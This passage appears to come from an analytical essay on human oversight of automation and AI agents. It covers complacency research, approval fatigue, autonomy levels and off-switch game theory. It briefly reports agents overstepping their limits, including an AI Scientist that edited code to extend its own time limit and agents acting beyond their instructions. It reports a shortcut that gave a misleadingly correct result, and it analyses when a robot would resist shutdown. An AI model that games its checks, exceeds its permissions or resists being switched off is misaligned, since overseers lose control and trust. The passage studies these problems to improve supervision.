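The danger seems to arise when automation chooses what to do as well as gathering or analysing information. In six experiments that compared the two kinds, automation's correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68, and its correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The second figure is uncertain because only some of the six tested a breakdown. But the result is plausible, because someone who chooses each action has to keep thinking about the situation. If so, people who may have to take over should keep making some of the decisions.

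### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning's objection that most of these participants were students also applies to the lumberjack effect. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report that licensed nuclear crews in a simulator didn't show this trade-off. The crews worked with different degrees of support from a computerised aid, from none to high, and their situation awareness rose with automation instead of falling.

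Jamieson and Skraaning had a theoretical reason to expect that the results of student experiments wouldn't carry over to control rooms. In their earlier reply to Kaber, they argued that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, because the behaviour of a complex system emerges from its parts in ways nobody can predict. On this view, more student experiments would not help control room designers.

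Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important is that the automation never failed. In the scenarios, a valve failed to close, but the aid that helped the crew with their procedures kept working. An aid that works well should help people deal with a stuck valve, and a more advanced aid may help more. A test of the lumberjack effect requires the aid itself to disappear or make an error, such as recommending the wrong step.

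This objection limits what the experiment shows about the lumberjack effect, but not its practical value. Valves stick in real plants, and operators have to cope with them while their computers keep working. For that kind of failure, the experiment gives some reason to think more automation won't harm an experienced crew's performance.

Wickens and colleagues also criticise the measure of situation awareness, in which operators judged which readings were important for the state of the plant. An operator could know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, so a good score might reflect training rather than awareness of the plant's current state. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show the improvement there that is supposed to accompany the harm.

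Wickens and colleagues also make a weaker point. They think Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings, in which the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with higher automation. Experts' complaints deserve attention, but if Endsley is right that people judge their own awareness badly, we can't tell from their ratings whether awareness fell.

The remaining objection is that eight crews may be too few, and a rough calculation supports it. Suppose each crew works under both a low and a high degree of automation, and the average difference in performance is half the standard deviation of the differences across crews, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect. With eight crews, a standard statistical test would detect this difference only about 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 34 crews.

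In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) maintained their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues call the question open, which is the better reading because the control-room experiment doesn't refute the lumberjack effect and the student experiments don't establish it for professionals.

A decisive experiment would use licensed crews and make the aid itself fail without warning. It would also measure the same crews' routine performance and test what they knew about the plant just before the failure. A crew that has seen the aid fail will be more alert to the next failure, so each crew can provide only one good measurement of its response to a surprise failure. Researchers would then have to compare separate groups, with about 64 crews in each to detect a medium effect. Few researchers could recruit that many licensed crews, so they would probably have to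 pool results from several simulators over many years.

### Advice from AI

A doctor who reads an AI system's diagnosis can lose touch with the decision, much as someone waiting to take over a machine can lose touch with what it is doing. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that systems meant to support a decision often automate it unintentionally. If the AI does the analysis, the person risks becoming a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. They did not establish this by experiment, but it fits the finding that breakdowns do more harm when the automation chooses what to do.

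Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. A doctor makes an error of omission by overlooking a tumour because the software didn't flag it, and an error of commission by ordering an operation that the software wrongly recommended. In the first case, the doctor treats the lack of a flag as evidence that there is no tumour, which is hard to notice because there is no recommendation to question.

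Endsley describes how a recommendation can distort even a careful review. People tend to start from the AI's answer and then gather information to confirm or reject it, which makes them more likely to find support for it. Examining the case first would give them a more independent view. Her fourth irony is that people are supposed to correct the AI's biases, yet the more capable the AI is, the harder those biases are to see. Her fifth is that the more naturally an AI communicates, the harder it is to judge whether it is trustworthy, since a fluent answer reads equally well whether it is true or false.

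Her first irony, that AI is still not very intelligent, describes the systems of early 2023 and has become outdated much faster than the others. The argument about supervision doesn't depend on it, because if AI makes fewer mistakes, its users get less practice at finding them.

Operators can also make too little use of a computer's help. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer, which added to their workload.

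*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covers 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but statistically reliable.

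People and AI together tended to do better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Combining the two led to losses on tasks that involved making decisions, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content.

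Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so their averages come from older AI and can't be carried over to current models. But if AI now outperforms people on more tasks, the conditions under which human involvement reduced accuracy have become more common. The experiments also provide little evidence about reviewers who work with the same system for years and learn where it fails.

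### How a review can lower accuracy

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 950 right. A reviewer who judges the same cases alone gets 800 right, and the two make their mistakes independently.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 760 | 190 | 950 |
| AI wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The reviewer disagrees with the AI in 230 cases, and the AI is right in 190 (83%) of them. The final decisions are right in 800 cases if the reviewer always follows their own judgement, 875 if they override the AI in a random half of the disagreements, and 950 if they approve everything. A reviewer who approves everything without checking therefore produces more accurate decisions than one who conscientiously judges each case.

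But a reviewer with 80% accuracy can still improve on the AI. Suppose they override it only when they have strong evidence, and they are right in 20 of the 30 cases where they do so. They correct 20 errors and introduce 10, so the number of correct decisions rises from 950 to 960. For yes-or-no decisions in which all errors are equally bad, review improves accuracy whenever more than half of the overrides are correct. The reviewer's overall accuracy matters less than their ability to recognise when they know better than the AI.

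This ability may explain why combinations of people and AI do well when the people are better than the AI, since someone who knows a task well is probably also better at judging when to trust the machine. Anchoring matters because it can weaken this judgment. If the AI's answer persuades the reviewer in 15 of the 20 cases they would have corrected, but in none of the 10 where they would wrongly overrule it, they correct 5 errors and introduce 10. The total then falls to 945, five fewer than without review.

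An employer can't learn much from the override rate about how well a reviewer is supervising. A reviewer who overrides 3% of decisions could be making the system better or worse, depending on which 3% they choose.

### Rules that assume a capable overseer

Governments have often required human oversight without this kind of evidence. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that they assume, without testing, that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies require of them.

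Green's more serious charge is that human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. A benefits agency might be unable to defend software that wrongly refuses disabled people if the software acted alone. Once an official has to approve each refusal, the agency can present the official as a safeguard and keep the software. If the official rarely catches an error, claimants are little better protected, but the public seems to have less reason to object. The official may also take the blame for the software's mistakes.

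Whether an oversight requirement does harm depends on what the agency would have done without it. If the agency would have abandoned the software, the requirement does harm by keeping it in use. If the agency would have used the software anyway, an official who catches a few errors is a slight improvement, provided they don't introduce more errors than they catch. Green's survey can show that the policies exist and lack support, but it can't show what each agency would have done without them.

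Green's general claim that people are unable to supervise algorithms also goes too far if it means that review never works. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled include many in which people improved on the AI. It is fairer to conclude that nobody should assume review works, and this is enough to support Green's proposal. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm and to provide evidence for any human oversight it relies on. The public would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

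### Restoring the capacity to supervise

Defenders of human oversight can reply that the failures come from badly designed jobs rather than fixed human limits. Bainbridge herself suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on simulators where that isn't practical. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much operators value their skills, and running the process manually would also have given them practice.

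The National Academies cite experiments in which periods of manual work reduced workload, improved performance and helped people retain their skills. Some also found that operators were more engaged during the manual periods. Those results don't show that operators watch the automation more closely once it is running again, so manual practice is better supported as a remedy for lost skill than for lost attention.

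Training also can't prepare operators for every fault, however good the simulator, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

Better displays are another remedy. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), an article on flight crews, argues that the main job of human factors specialists is to specify how an interface conveys what the automation is doing, including when it "performs as designed" but still causes a safety problem. NASA training slides similarly state that transparent automation can reduce the greater problems that follow when highly automated systems fail. But the National Academies point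 out that transparency helps only once the person is paying attention to the system. The army pilots in Vogl and colleagues' experiment also found that a fuller explanation gave them more to read.

Bainbridge recommended that automation fail obviously and that alarms signal events that are rare but urgent. If people have to check a computer's individual decisions, the computer must make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. A company that installs AI to decide faster than people may have to give up some of that speed if it wants people to review the decisions.

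Workload is often the easiest thing to change. An official who reviews 400 benefit claims in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, including the time to open the file. Reviewing 100 claims a day instead would allow almost five minutes for each, enough to read a medical letter. The agency would then need four times as many reviewers, or would have to choose which claims most need a person. More time won't help if the official lacks the information or authority to reach a different decision.

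These remedies suit tasks that people can practise and that leave time to think. Bainbridge held that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded, they shouldn't build the process.

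## Self-governance: systems that choose how to reach a goal

The operators Bainbridge described supervised machines that followed procedures engineers had written in advance, so the operators could look up what a machine was supposed to do next. An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, so its supervisor may have no procedure to compare them with. This makes three assumptions of supervisory control less reliable: that supervisors can see what the machine is doing, that they have time to act, and that the machine complies.

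### Automation, capability and autonomy

A thermostat is automation because it does a job that somebody would otherwise do by hand. It can run all winter without attention, but it has almost no autonomy in the sense used here, because it only turns the heating on or off by following a rule that a person set.

A chess engine plays better than any person and looks many moves ahead. But when a player uses it to analyse a finished game, it only displays moves, which the player can ignore. If the player connects the same engine to an online account and lets it play, its autonomy rises while its capability stays the same. Even then, it can only move pieces on a board.

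A coding agent may be less reliable at its job than a chess engine, but it has many more choices about how to do it. If a user asks the agent to make a website load faster, the agent might rewrite a function, compress the images, install new software or delete files that look unused. Self-governance here means that the user chooses the goal and the agent chooses the subgoals. If the user requires the agent to get permission for every command, the agent becomes less autonomous but remains just as capable.

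Researchers and companies draw these lines in different places. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an agent. They treat autonomy as one of five dimensions, separate from learning and adaptation and from goal-directed behaviour. They also cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which users of agents were unsure of their own role, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over.

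### Delegating discretion

People have long delegated actions to machines. A driver who fastens a seatbelt delegates the action of holding them in place during a crash, but the belt does not choose how to do it. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that people who use AI agents also delegate discretion, the judgement about which procedure to follow.

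Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asks for and what the agent does the *goal-plan-execution gap*. The agent's language model can misread the goal, or make a sensible plan that goes wrong when a tool fails. The agent can also drop one of the user's constraints. Sakana AI saw this happen in 2024 while testing its AI Scientist, a system for automating research. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster.

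Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test how well agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, perform ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory calculates the averages for each fly and then averages across the flies.

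The agent's answer was close enough to the correct one to pass, but the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". When the team examined the agent's method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average.

An agent can get the right answer with a flawed method. Suppose five flies speed up by 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 5, so an agent that uses only the third fly gets the right answer. If the fifth fly speeds up by 18 instead of 8, the average is 7, but the agent still reports 5. Data from a single fly also doesn't show how much flies vary, so a scientist can't judge whether the light had a consistent effect.

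Passi and Singh propose four conditions for effective oversight, which the fly task illustrates.

- *Knowledge*: the scientist understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, including that it may take shortcuts.
- *Observation*: the scientist can see that the agent skipped the calculation for each fly.
- *Control*: the scientist can require that calculation, or forbid the shortcut.
- *Intervention*: the scientist can stop or rerun the analysis before anybody relies on it.

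Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control, because a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh say that the builders of the agents they observed focus on intervention and sometimes control, and neglect knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

### What a supervisor can see

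Ferrell and Sheridan thought a report of "OK" might be enough after a success. The agent in the fly task could have sent that report, and its output would have supported it. When a machine chooses its own method, the supervisor may need to see the method as well as the result.

Showing users everything a system did doesn't solve the problem, because there can be too much to read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A user could instead ask an agent to explain what it did, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

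They recommend showing a few cues that reveal important failures while there is still time to act. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to determine when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so if one line doesn't rise as the other falls, something has already gone wrong.

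This check takes seconds but doesn't catch every error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph will still look plausible. A display built around known failures may not reveal new ones, and an agent that chooses its own methods has more ways to produce them.

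Users can reduce the system's discretion by specifying the method themselves. The laboratory's researchers debated whether to give agents a minimal prompt, with little more than the goal and the data, or a maximal one that adds intermediate steps and helper functions. In one small experiment, the maximal prompt produced slightly better results but made the agent more expensive to run. A scientist also has to spend time writing the maximal prompt, and may end up doing much of the thinking that the agent was supposed to do.

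Passi and Singh's cases show that an agent's output can conceal its failures, but they can't show how often this happens. The laboratory was also testing agents and examined their records afterwards, so its experience provides less evidence about watching an agent while it works.

### Five roles for the user

A designer who can't make every step visible can still decide when the agent has to involve its user. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five levels of autonomy by the role the user plays. To show that the levels don't depend on the technology, they imagine that at every level a user asks the same model, with the same tools, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

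| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plans and directs the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does some of the tasks | Edits the plan, does other tasks and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the research, asking for advice | Gives feedback and requests changes, but can't take over directly |
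| 4 | Approver | Works alone except when it meets an obstacle or a consequential step | Supplies passwords and accepts or rejects proposals |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Can read the log or shut the agent down |

The word "approver" is easy to misread, because the user at level 4 sees only occasional requests. A programmer who has to approve every command also gives approvals, but is much more involved than a level 4 user.

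Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a developer can have a very capable agent consult its user before each action, or let a limited one run unattended on a narrow task such as processing calculations in the background.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ExxonMobil, uses separate scales for what a system can do and what it is allowed to do, and describes two of the company's systems. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and complete a whole repair, but a person supervises it and approves the consequential steps because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems use. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only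 give advice, partly because engineers cannot reverse a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is in a well.

Both systems operate one level of autonomy below what they are capable of, which shows that a system can be useful without having all the autonomy it could handle. ExxonMobil chose these examples to illustrate its own framework, so they aren't evidence of how common this is.

Zheng and colleagues still treat capability as an upper limit on autonomy. This makes sense for open-ended work, where poor judgement can cause harm in many ways, but it works less well for simple machines. On their scales, the least capable systems may act only when a person calls on them, which would seem to rule out the thermostat. They also say that a less capable system can have more freedom within a tightly limited scope. This is the better principle, because how much autonomy is wise depends on what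 the system could damage as well as how capable it is.

Feng and colleagues' own proposal for measuring autonomy, the *assisted evaluation*, makes the separation less clear. Testers first run an agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, they repeat the tasks with increasing help until it succeeds, and the amount of help it needed determines its level.

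If a developer puts a better model into an agent and changes nothing else, the agent needs less help, so its level may rise even though nobody has redesigned the user's role. The opposite mistake, rating an agent too low, is more dangerous. An incompetent agent that never consults anyone might need so much help to succeed that testers put it at level 2. A buyer could take this to mean that the agent works closely with its user, when it would actually proceed without asking and fail.

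Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. They would also require developers to submit evidence that the agent does not exceed that level. That evidence should be a record of when the agent consults its user and whether it waits for an answer, since a success rate measures neither.

### The time it takes to approve

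Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions to finish a job and its user spends 10 seconds approving each one. The approvals take about 5.6 hours. A job the agent could have finished alone in 45 minutes now takes more than six hours, which may remove most of the time saved by using an agent. A user who only watches sees an action every 1.35 seconds on average, so if they take 10 seconds to stop a mistake, the agent will have taken about seven more actions.

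Ten seconds is also a short time to understand an unfamiliar command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A user approving 2,000 actions would make nearly all of those decisions after the fiftieth.

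The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users might be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. Still, we would expect the decline within a session based on the research on complacency.

The rule for deciding when a review is worth its cost applies here. For an engineer paid $60 an hour, a 10-second review costs about 17 cents. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. If the engineer catches 13.6% of these, reviewing every command pays only when a dangerous command would cost more than about $1,200. At a 5% catch rate, the threshold is about $3,300. Damage to a live payments database could easily exceed either amount, so reviewing every command there might be worthwhile even though the engineer would miss most of the dangerous ones.

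Plans are a sensible place to look for bad judgement because they show how an agent has chosen to reach its goal. People may also be better at reviewing plans than individual actions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to carry out individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. However, people who reviewed both with equal care could produce the same pattern if nearly all the actions were safe and many of the plans were not what they wanted.

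### Whether developers are free to choose

Developers who can choose any level of autonomy have reason to choose a high one, because approval takes time that they and their users would rather save. Passi and Singh argue that the market often rewards agents that finish a job smoothly over agents whose work people can inspect.

Users can also undo a cautious design. Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action by default. By Anthropic's figures from mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. Anthropic's customer Gusto adopted the automated check because frequent permission requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing them entirely.

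In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It reported that business customers who used the check submitted about 25% more code changes for review. The check may not have caused the increase, because teams that were already more productive may have adopted it sooner. But a company that believed the figure would find it hard to go back to manual approval.

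Anthropic also justified the change on safety grounds, since the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests for approval wear people out, but points out that the check still missed 11%. If Anthropic's tests are right, requiring less human approval was both faster and safer, so this case can't show what the company would have done if speed and safety had conflicted.

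One explanation for ExxonMobil's restraint is that the company owns the wells and the data, so it bears much of the loss when a system damages them. A software company gains when customers use its agent more, but the customers bear much of the loss if the agent deletes their files. Developers have a choice, as Feng and colleagues claim, but those who lose little from a failure have less reason to choose caution. Customers can correct for this by setting their own limits, as ExxonMobil does, but only if the product allows it and their staff don't switch the limits off.

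### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers a period before the default changed, reports that experienced Claude Code users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for less experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

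Anthropic's researchers interpret this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. The reasons for interrupting give some support to this interpretation. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

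Experienced users may instead have become complacent. They didn't interrupt Claude in about 91% of turns, and we can't tell from the figures whether they were reading its output or were away. Some of the interruptions had little to do with supervision. In 7% of cases, for example, users stopped Claude because they had enough help to continue alone.

People can interrupt a higher share of turns and still intervene less often for the amount of work the agent does, because turns vary in length. Suppose a beginner's turns last one minute and an experienced user's last three. Interrupting 5% of the beginner's turns means about five interruptions per 100 minutes of work, while interrupting 9% of the experienced user's turns means about three. In practice, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

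People who dislike the tool may leave long before their 750th session, so the experienced group could consist largely of people who trusted it from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the original default pushed beginners towards approving each action.

The study also doesn't establish whether the interruptions prevented any harm, but Anthropic did report outcomes for its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent may have needed less correction because it had improved. However, the figures don't measure how good the remaining interventions were, and Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

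The later experiment with paid testers is evidence of complacency among people who approve actions one by one. It didn't test people who watch an agent and interrupt it, so it can't show which reading of the usage study is right. To find out, researchers could plant mistakes in automatically approved sessions and compare the share that new and experienced users stop in time.

Even if experienced programmers do supervise well, this may not hold for other work. Anthropic notes that people can test software and compare versions before releasing it, but checking a legal or medical answer may take as much expertise as producing it. In its data from other companies' agents, people were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, which suggests that involvement falls as tasks get harder. Anthropic warns that its method tends to overestimate involvement.

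The usage study partly supports Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy is a design decision. The length of the longest turns nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, and it rose smoothly instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a new model. This suggests that capability alone didn't determine how long people let the agent work. The developer didn't determine it alone either, because users decided how much to approve and Claude sometimes stopped to ask questions. Claude did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic concludes that an agent's autonomy depends on the model, the user and the product together. A certificate based only on the developer's design would therefore leave out part of what determines that autonomy.

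### Whether a machine will let people stop it

Interrupting an agent works only if the agent complies. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its own agents had sometimes attempted actions well beyond what its staff had asked for. An agent can resist being switched off without any instinct for self-preservation because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. An off switch can be an obstacle to finishing a task, as the time limit was for the AI Scientist's experiment.

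*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell et al., 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer. To defer, it tells the human what it proposes to do and lets them allow it or press the switch.

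Suppose the robot believes that its proposed action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the human never makes a mistake, they allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot should therefore defer, because deferring keeps the benefit of the good action and avoids the harm of the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that deferring is always the best option if the human decides perfectly and the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because the human's decision gives the robot information about its own goal.

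Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4, so it is worth asking a human who is wrong 30% of the time but not one who is wrong half the time.

The result changes if the robot is more confident. If it believes the action is good with probability 0.95, acting immediately is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the robot should defer only if *e* is below 0.05. In general, when gains and losses are equal, a robot that favours acting should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is, so fewer humans meet this standard as the robot becomes more certain.

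Higher stakes can make deferring worthwhile again. If the bad outcome has a value of −100 instead of −10, the robot that is 95% confident gains 4.5 on average by acting and 9.5 − 14.5*e* by deferring, so it should defer whenever *e* is below about 0.34. This helps only if the robot has an accurate estimate of how bad the outcome could be.

A system is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the same reasoning would lead a robot to refuse to defer to a competent adult if it wrongly rated itself as more reliable.

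Real reviewers also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose a reviewer allows 86.4% of bad actions, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, and blocks 3% of good ones. When the robot is 60% confident that its action is good, deferring is worth about 2.4, slightly more than the 2 it gets by acting without asking. When it is 95% confident, deferring is worth about 8.8, less than the 9 it gets by acting. A supervisor who approves almost everything gives the robot little reason to ask, so in this model the assumption that the machine will comply depends partly on how well the supervisor reviews its actions.

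Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered human error, but assumed that people err mainly when little is at stake. The testers who allowed clearly dangerous commands don't fit that assumption. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues object in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that the original calculations use an unrealistic model of human error and assume that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

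The game also assumes that asking the human doesn't lower the payoff. If the human's time counts as a loss of 1 unit, deferring is worth only 8.5, so the robot that is 95% confident does better by acting, even when the human is faultless. With 2,000 actions to approve, this loss is hard to ignore. The game also has only one decision, and the robot does exactly what it said it would do. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) suggests that real exchanges may involve repeated interactions. It also supports the original paper's central idea by proving that, when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

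A robot won't necessarily accept correction just because it has some doubt about what people want, since it may be uncertain about the wrong things. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines games in which the system has a 10% chance of pursuing a wrongly specified reward because of a sign error. In one game, the human can expect to lose whatever they do. In another, the human can still expect to gain from some strategies, so a mistaken goal doesn't always make supervision useless.

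The robot might also have other ways to resolve its doubt. In the first example, knowing whether the action is good raises the robot's expected result from 2 to 6, wherever the knowledge comes from. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that a robot with another source of the same information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. A robot that knows something the human doesn't may also have reason to distrust the human's decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that such private information can lead even a robot with the right goals to resist shutdown.

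*The Oversight Game* also describes Nayebi's alternative, which doesn't depend on uncertainty. It ranks the system's objectives in strict order, so that no gain on a lower one can outweigh a loss on a higher one. If accepting human correction ranks above finishing the task, the robot has no reason to disable the switch, however confident it is. This approach still requires someone to build a system that actually has those priorities.

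The off-switch game has the same problem. It assumes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for the human, and leaves open whether training can give a language model that goal. Until developers can check whether it has, they have good reason to put the means of stopping an agent where the agent can't reach it.

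## Learning and adaptability: supervising a system that changes

Supervisory control depends on the supervisor knowing how the machine normally behaves, and supervisors learn much of this from experience. If the machine changes, some of that experience no longer applies, and the supervisor may not know which part.

### Four ways behaviour can change

A system can *learn while it is in use*. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes software that controls sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor office building and adjusts to the traffic by trial and error. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the software learns to leave idle lifts there, and afterwards it has to learn to stop. The building manager therefore can't reliably predict where idle lifts will be today from where they were last month, but still knows that the software is designed to keep passengers' waits short. Trial and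 error produces mistakes even when the software works as designed, so the manager can't treat every long wait as a fault.

Tsamados and colleagues point out that providers regularly change both their models and the products around them, and that users can train a model further themselves. A supervisor's experience with a system is a good guide until the next update, after which only part of it applies. If nobody tells the supervisor about the update, they have no reason to doubt what they know.

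A system can *adapt within a single task or conversation* without any lasting change. Language models do better on an unfamiliar task after seeing a few examples of it, as *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) notes. If a clerk shows a model three addresses in the office's preferred format, it will probably put the fourth in that format too. A new conversation starts without those examples, unless the product saves notes between conversations. The clerk therefore can't assume that the model will use the format without being shown the examples again.

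Even an unchanged model can behave differently from run to run, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. An agent that gets a task right nine times in ten will succeed in all of its first five runs 59% of the time, so five clean runs don't rule out a 10% failure rate. A long record is good evidence of how often the agent fails, but it doesn't show whether the next run will fail.

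A supervisor who sees a strange answer can often find its source by elimination. Repeating the request several times shows whether the answer varies by chance. If it doesn't, trying the request in a new conversation shows whether something said earlier was responsible. If the strange answer persists, the supervisor can check whether the system was updated and compare it with the old version, if that is still available. For a system that learns in use, engineers need a copy saved before the change to make this comparison. These checks take time, so they suit office work better than flying a plane. It's also possible that the system hasn't changed but its surroundings have, as when ice forms on a wing.

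### A mental model that goes out of date

A supervisor uses their *mental model*, or understanding of how a system works, to decide where to look and to predict what will happen next. Endsley's second irony of AI is that the more intelligent and adaptive a system is, the less able people are to understand it.

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley gives two reasons why users may misunderstand an AI system. The first is that machine learning doesn't produce a set of rules that anyone can read, and even the developers may not know which features of a situation the system uses. Users therefore have to work out its abilities from experience, and they often get them wrong. Endsley cites research by Druce and colleagues, who found that people readily form very inaccurate mental models of AI systems and are hard to talk out of them. The second reason is that the system can change after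 the user has formed a mental model, and the user may not notice.

An update can do harm even if it makes the system more accurate. In a made-up example, hospital software reads 10,000 scans. A radiologist has learned that it makes most of its mistakes on blurred scans, so she rereads all of those and corrects every mistake in them.

| Version | Errors in 1,000 blurred scans | Errors in 1,000 scans showing implants | Errors in 8,000 other scans | Total errors | Errors left after her review |
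|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 5 | 15 | 100 | 20 |
| New | 10 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 50 |

The update removes 40% of the software's errors, but the number that the radiologist misses rises from 20 to 50. If she reread the scans showing implants instead, which would take about as long, only 20 would remain. A hospital that tracked only the software's accuracy would record an improvement.

Endsley recommends refresher training when a system changes, and testing each new version with its users before it goes into service. Either could help the radiologist. She also wants displays that show how well the system can handle the current situation, since these can reflect a change the user has missed.

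However, a provider that updates its software every week can't retrain every user each time, so relying on retraining favours fewer, larger updates, which would delay corrections to dangerous faults. Retraining also works less well for systems that learn in use, because if a system changes a little every day, there is no obvious day on which to hold the course.

### When there is no normal output

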